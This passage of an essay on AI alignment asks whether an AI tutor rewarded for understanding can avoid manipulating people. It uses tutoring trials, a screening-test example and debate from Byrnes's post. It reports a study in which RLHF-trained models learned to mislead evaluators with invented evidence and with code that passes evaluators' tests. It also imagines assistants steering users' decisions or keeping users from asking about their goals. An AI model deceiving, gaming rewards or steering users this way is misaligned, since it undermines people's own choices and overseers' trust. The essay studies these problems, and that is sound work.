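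A six-year-old can't give informed consent to years with an AI tutor, and the tutor will have helped shape whatever the child thinks of it at sixteen. Parents and teachers would therefore have to keep checking whether the child was learning to question the tutor, and be able to end the lessons if not.

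## An AI rewarded for the user's understanding

A tutor could aim for a child to understand the lesson, which is a narrower goal than making the child autonomous. Understanding looks like a safer target than wellbeing or autonomy, because many questions have right answers and a teacher can test whether someone knows them. But the tutor still has to change the child's beliefs, and new beliefs can change what the child wants.

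Steven Byrnes discusses this difficulty in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a post from 2026. Byrnes works on the safety of AI that would resemble the human brain, and has in mind a future AI that discovers important truths and explains them to us. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The AI will have to explain things that are new and unintuitive.
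2. It will explain them badly unless it cares whether people end up understanding.
3. An AI that cares will plan. It will notice where someone is confused and look for a way to set them straight.
4. Such planning aims at people's beliefs, and beliefs are entangled with desires.
5. The AI is therefore planning changes that affect what people want, and nobody has a definition that separates doing this well from manipulating them.

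"Caring" needn't involve feelings. It only means that the AI chooses its words according to whether they will produce understanding.

### Does a good explanation need a plan?

People learn from textbooks and other explanations that can't respond to them, although the author has usually planned for confused readers. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the learning platform Eedi used a randomised trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools to measure how much a responsive tutor adds. When a pupil got the first question of a maths unit wrong, the platform either showed a prewritten hint about that mistake or opened a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, an AI model that Google trained for teaching. A human tutor checked each of LearnLM's messages before the pupil saw it.

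| What the pupil did next | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, with a human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the same question on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got at least one of the follow-up questions right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Solved the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

This supports Byrnes's claim, since tutors who could respond to a pupil's confusion did better than hints that couldn't. But the human tutors' lead over the hints shrank from 26 percentage points on the repeated question to 4.5 on the next unit, so much of their added benefit was help with the question at hand. LearnLM's lead over the human tutors on the next unit is uncertain, because the 95% interval runs from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead.

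The plan can also be short. A commenter on Byrnes's post would mostly let an AI influence people's beliefs only about questions they have asked, without the AI considering what they might do as a result. The commenter thinks this would already help a great deal. The AI could not explain a danger in a particular way to get a law passed, though it could still choose what to emphasise within a single answer.

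How closely beliefs and desires are linked depends on the subject. A geometry proof will hardly change what anyone wants, but a lesson on how farmers keep pigs might.

### Three explanations of one medical test

Suppose Alice is deciding whether to take a screening test, and asks her assistant to explain it. The numbers here are invented. Out of 1,000 people like her, 10 have the disease. The test detects 9 of them, but it gives a positive result for 99 of the 990 healthy people. So only 9 of the 108 people who test positive, or 1 in 12, have the disease. Over ten years, screening all 1,000 prevents 2 deaths and leads to 20 unnecessary operations.

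One smooth explanation compares the test to a good smoke alarm and adds that the test is right for 90% of ill people and 90% of healthy people. Alice finds this very clear and remembers the figures, but she thinks a positive result would mean she was 90% likely to be ill.

In another explanation, the assistant asks her to work out how many of the 1,000 people would test positive and how many of those would be ill. She guesses wrong, then tries again and gets the right answer. She feels less sure of herself afterwards, but she can now do the same calculation for a different disease.

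A third explanation uses the same exercise with better hints, so it also feels clear. It then gives both ten-year figures and a long, truthful description of what recovering from the operation is like.

| Explanation | How clear it felt | Quiz on the facts given | A new problem | Predicting the assistant's advice on another test | What Alice decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 9/10 | 9/10 | 2/10 | 3/10 | Takes the test, misunderstanding what a positive result means |
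| Worked | 5/10 | 9/10 | 9/10 | 8/10 | Weighs it up herself |
| Worked, then the operation in detail | 9/10 | 9/10 | 9/10 | 9/10 | Declines |

The smooth explanation feels clearer than the worked one, but it prepares Alice much less well for the new problem, which tests *transfer*, the ability to use an idea in an unfamiliar case. The quiz doesn't distinguish between the two explanations because it only tests recall of facts that Alice has just heard.

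Asking Alice to predict the assistant's advice is useful when she needs to understand the assistant itself, for example to know when to rely on it. But an assistant can score well on this measure by behaving more simply. If it advised everyone against every test, Alice could predict its advice perfectly without knowing whether the advice was good.

The explanation that describes the operation in detail passes every check. So would a version that gave the same figures and described, just as truthfully, the lives of the two people whom screening saved. Alice would probably take the test after hearing that version. A reward for understanding gives both versions the same score, so any other incentive can determine which one she hears. If a clinic paid the company a penny for each booking and the company included that penny in the assistant's reward, the assistant would learn to tell people about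 the two survivors.

A longer quiz wouldn't solve this. There are hundreds of true facts about screening, and no conversation can cover them all. Alice may learn everything on the quiz, but the facts that influence her may be ones it leaves out.

### Feeling taught and being taught

How clear a lesson feels can differ from how well students can apply it to new problems. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) compared two ways of teaching the same material to 149 physics students at Harvard. In one, the instructor gave a fluent lecture and solved the sample problems while students filled in the answers. In the other, students first tried those problems in small groups and then saw the same solutions. Each student had one class of each kind, on different topics.

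Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on a test after the active class than after a lecture, but their feeling of having learned was 0.56 standard deviations lower. The researchers attributed the lower feeling partly to the effort of the active class, which students took as a sign that they were learning badly. An AI tutor rewarded for these students' feeling of having learned would have learned to lecture. The tests came straight after class, so they don't show which students remembered more a month later.

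Students' feelings about how much they have learned aren't always misleading. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students felt they had learned more from active sessions than from lectures. The paper suggests that students at this stage may be better judges of their own learning. But *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* found, as at Harvard, that fewer students felt they had learned a great deal in classes with a lot of group activity (about 67.5%) than in classes with little (77%). A feeling of clarity is probably least reliable for beginners, who also most need explanations.

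LearnLM was told to guide pupils with questions, and its tutors found that it sometimes kept asking after pupils had solved the problem and wanted to leave. Of the tutors' edits, 44.3% adjusted the pace to avoid exasperating pupils. An AI rewarded only for transfer might have no reason to stop asking questions when a pupil wants to leave.

### More convincing without being more correct

When people judge explanations by how convincing they are, training can make the explanations worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and readers had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and programmers had ten minutes to check it.

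The training rewards imitated human judgment. For the passages, the researchers used reward models trained on people's evaluations. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because their evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. After training, people approved of the models' output 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the output was hardly more correct. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer.

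| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, with a reward model made for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, with a reward model based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In training, the models had learned to choose or invent evidence that readers found convincing, and to write tangled, incorrect programs that still passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators weren't careless, since the readers used their full three minutes both before and after the training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

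Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers. Those models got better at the tasks and misled people far less often, which suggests that the original reward caused the problem. But this remedy requires knowing the correct answers, and nobody knows them for the discoveries Byrnes has in mind. People would have to rely on the AI's explanation to judge whether it was right.

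School subjects have answer keys, but developers of AI tutors often don't use them to measure learning. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutors based on language models. Only 34 measured a later result, such as what students had learned or how well they did a task. Some tutors are trained with a reward based on a simulated student's predicted chance of getting the next question right. In one simulation, rewarding quick solutions led the tutor to give away more answers. Adak and colleagues warn that if a simulated student is easy to exploit, the tutor can earn reward for the wrong thing without anyone noticing.

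The choice of measure also matters with real students. In *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025), a tutor for mathematical proofs raised homework scores but had no significant effect on exam scores. In a five-month school trial in the review by Adak and colleagues, however, a system that adapted the order of practice problems to each student improved results on a final exam taken without help. So developers can reward and test something close to transfer, at least where an exam exists. None of these measures would detect the assistant that dwelt on Alice's operation.

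### How people tell counsel from manipulation

Byrnes thinks people use an intuition about free will to draw this line. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the act to Bob's will and say Bob manipulated Ahmed. This treats a person's will as a starting point that nothing else caused. But everyone's wishes have causes, and the better an AI can predict how its words will affect someone, the less sense it makes to treat that person's decision as a starting point. The example of the goddess who created Ernie raised the same problem for autonomy. Byrnes says we also judge by whether we like the result, so one person may call conduct "counsel" that another calls "manipulation".

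A commenter objected that we can define deception without free will, as one party saying false or partly true things that predictably give the other wrong beliefs, which the other then acts on. This definition covers Ahmed's button but not the detailed account of Alice's operation, because none of her beliefs need be wrong.

Byrnes considers several more formal ways to draw the line and finds that none of them solves the problem.

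### Leaving values as they would have been

In 2024 Max Harms proposed that an AI should increase people's power while leaving their values as they would have been if it had done nothing. In Harms's formula, the score of a policy π is

$$\text{empowerment}(\pi)\times\text{sim}\big(P(V\mid\pi),\,P(V\mid\pi_0)\big)$$

Here V stands for the person's values and π₀ for doing nothing. Empowerment is how much π increases the person's ability to shape the world by acting on their values, a different measure from the one in bits. The similarity term is 1 if the AI makes no difference to the person's values, and it falls towards 0 as the difference grows. Suppose a philosophy course has an empowerment of 10 and a similarity of 0.5, while a cookery course has an empowerment of 6 and a similarity of 0.9. The AI would teach cookery, because 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 is more than 10 × 0.5 = 5, even if the person would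 have been glad for philosophy to change their values.

Harms offered this only as a stopgap and noted the same drawback. The penalty also discourages an AI from protecting people. If a cult would have converted Alice in the AI's absence, the AI keeps her values closest to the baseline by letting the cult convert her, or even by converting her itself. Harms accepts this criticism and suggests comparing values only over a short time step. Harms has since discarded the whole formula because its measure of power was flawed and could reward an AI for making the world worse.

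Byrnes objected to the penalty because even plain facts can change what a person wants. In the comments, Harms replied that it should apply only to changes in *terminal* values, what someone wants for its own sake. The AI may change your plan to go to a shop by telling you it's closed, but it shouldn't change how much you care about pigs by telling you intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes then added a note to the post saying the objection might be overstated, but still had no idea how to give a brain-like AI such an abstract goal.

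Harms's distinction answers the objection about the shop, but it is harder to apply to the pig example. Someone who already cares about every animal that can suffer, and then learns that pigs can, has changed only their plans. Someone who always knew that pigs can suffer, but gives up bacon after the twentieth story, has probably changed a value. Both stop buying bacon, so the AI would need a good model of each person's mind to tell which kind of change it had caused.

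### What Alice would conclude on reflection

Another possible baseline is the conclusion the person would reach alone, with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. An AI counsels people if it moves them towards that conclusion and manipulates them if it moves them away from it. This standard permits teaching people philosophy but not recruiting them into a cult, unless they would have decided to join after reflecting on their own.

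Byrnes considers the idea worth pursuing but doubts that reflection has a well-defined result. A person with unlimited time might go mad, and it is unclear how many people would end up with true beliefs. Even in Alice's small decision, her conclusion might depend on whether she thought first about the operations or the deaths. Byrnes also doesn't know how to train a brain-like AI to aim for something so abstract. That objection is specific to Byrnes's project, and Byrnes declines to comment on language models in the post.

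A commenter describes a related idea from the Alignment Research Center, in which a person's possible future selves judge the AI's actions. Each future self can ask an honest AI what the alternatives would have led to. Suppose an advert is so persuasive that anyone who sees it wants to fill the world with paperclips. Most of the possible future selves never saw the advert and are horrified to learn what it would do, so the AI doesn't show it.

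This defends well against extreme persuasion, because the AI can't succeed by converting just one self. It helps less with Alice's decision, because the selves who heard about the operations may approve of declining the test, while those who heard about the survivors may approve of taking it. The result then depends on how many selves of each kind are included and how their verdicts are combined, and the commenter acknowledges that both are hard to decide.

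### Caring about the evidence but not the verdict

An AI could also supply relevant information without aiming at any particular conclusion. Byrnes says this fits our intuitions well, but rejects it because an AI with no interest in what people end up believing would be a poor explainer. Byrnes would prefer something like a "disagreeable nerd" who notices that we are confused and works out how to help.

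A commenter suggested that the AI try to make people fully understand the evidence and arguments without trying to influence what they conclude. If they understood an argument and still dismissed it because of a prior conviction, the AI wouldn't try to change their minds.

This seems to be the most promising of the proposals because it answers Byrnes's objection. Alice's assistant can care whether she understands the 1 in 12 without caring whether she books the test. It then has no reason to favour the operations over the survivors, so any such bias would be accidental rather than refined by training, though it could still be large. The separation between her understanding and her decision also breaks down when the evidence leaves only one reasonable conclusion. The proposal further assumes that the AI is right. As another commenter pointed out, a believer in a conspiracy theory can be just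 as eager for you to grasp the evidence, and may be unable to tell that they are wrong.

### Letting people judge

The remaining option is to give up on defining manipulation and train the AI to recognise the interactions that people consider manipulative. Byrnes expects anyone who works on language models to see this as the obvious solution. But human standards change, and an AI with other goals could gradually shift them until people accepted its conduct. Byrnes also notes that people should judge an interaction before it happens, since a successfully brainwashed person is happy about it afterwards.

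One commenter thought that an obedient AI could manage this well enough. The user would tell it to avoid anything they would consider manipulation and to report borderline cases. An AI that liked pink ponies might then report that it planned to keep describing futures with ponies attractively, and the user could tell it to stop. Another commenter replied that such an AI could steer the user away from ever asking, or arrange for someone else to ask instead.

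Both are plausible, and which is right depends on how strongly the AI's other goals compete with its obedience. For a present-day assistant, human judgment is probably the most practical safeguard, provided the judges are people the assistant hasn't talked to. A nurse who read Alice's conversation could see that the assistant had spent ten sentences on the operations and one on the deaths.

### Is there a definition to find?

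Byrnes suspects that manipulation has no precise definition that would be useful for this purpose. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, argued in the comments that one exists. A general intelligence probably solves a large problem by splitting it into smaller ones and assigning them to its parts. Each part could often reach its subgoal more easily by taking over the others, but if the parts did this all the time, the system couldn't solve anything complicated. So any powerful general intelligence must have some way for its parts to work together without manipulating each other, and Wentworth guesses that different minds would arrive at the same one.

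Byrnes replied that human minds don't have such separate parts. Someone who needs to dry a sweater before going out still keeps in mind that they want to look nice, so they don't shrink the sweater in a hot dryer. Wentworth answered that people often do get caught up in a subgoal and forget what it was for.

Wentworth admits that the argument doesn't supply the definition. Even if the argument is right about minds, it may not apply to an AI and its user. The parts of one mind serve the same overall goal, which can settle conflicts between them. Alice and her assistant may not share such a goal, and the conversation changes some of her own goals.

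Jacob Cannell, who proposed human empowerment as an objective for AI in 2022, took a different view. Byrnes had thought Cannell was hoping that an AI would learn what it means not to be manipulated itself, and then apply the idea to people, but Cannell said this wasn't his claim. He said an AI that optimised for human empowerment could find that manipulating people was the best way to increase their long-term potential, and he thinks every approach to alignment faces this trade-off, as parents do with their children. He may be right, but his approach no longer rules out manipulation, and how much it allows would depend on how the designers measure potential.

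### Teaching facts without steering choices

Much teaching can target factual understanding without involving a person's values. An AI rewarded for how well its pupils solve transfer problems in algebra has little to gain from changing their politics. Where facts bear on a choice, the designers could try to hold values at their default, as a path-specific objective would. But they would first have to separate factual understanding from values, and the two can overlap. Alice's new dread of surgery, for example, is partly knowledge of what surgery is like.

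They can at least measure how much the choice of details steers users. Suppose a company gives 1,000 users the version about the operations and 1,000 similar users the version about the survivors. Both groups average 9 out of 10 on the quiz and on new problems, but 30% of one group book the test and 60% of the other do. The choice of details has changed the decisions of about 300 people in every 1,000, with no difference in measured understanding. The experiment can't show which version is neutral, and perhaps neither is. But the company learns from it that its emphasis matters and that somebody other than the clinic should decide on it.

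Another commenter's proposal suggests a second check, which is whether people's decisions vary with what they care about, since a manipulator would lead everyone to the same decision. Everyone who learns about the test should arrive at 1 in 12, whatever they care about, but people who mainly fear surgery should often decide differently from people who mainly fear the disease. If nearly all of both groups decline, the assistant has probably been steering them. A subtler system could pass this check by detecting each person's initial leanings and reinforcing them, so the company would also have to compare people's decisions with what they had said mattered to them before using the assistant.

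A doctor who explains the test also has to choose what to emphasize, and is probably biased. But patients see different doctors, with different biases. If one assistant explains the test to ten million people with the same emphasis, their decisions all shift in the same direction.
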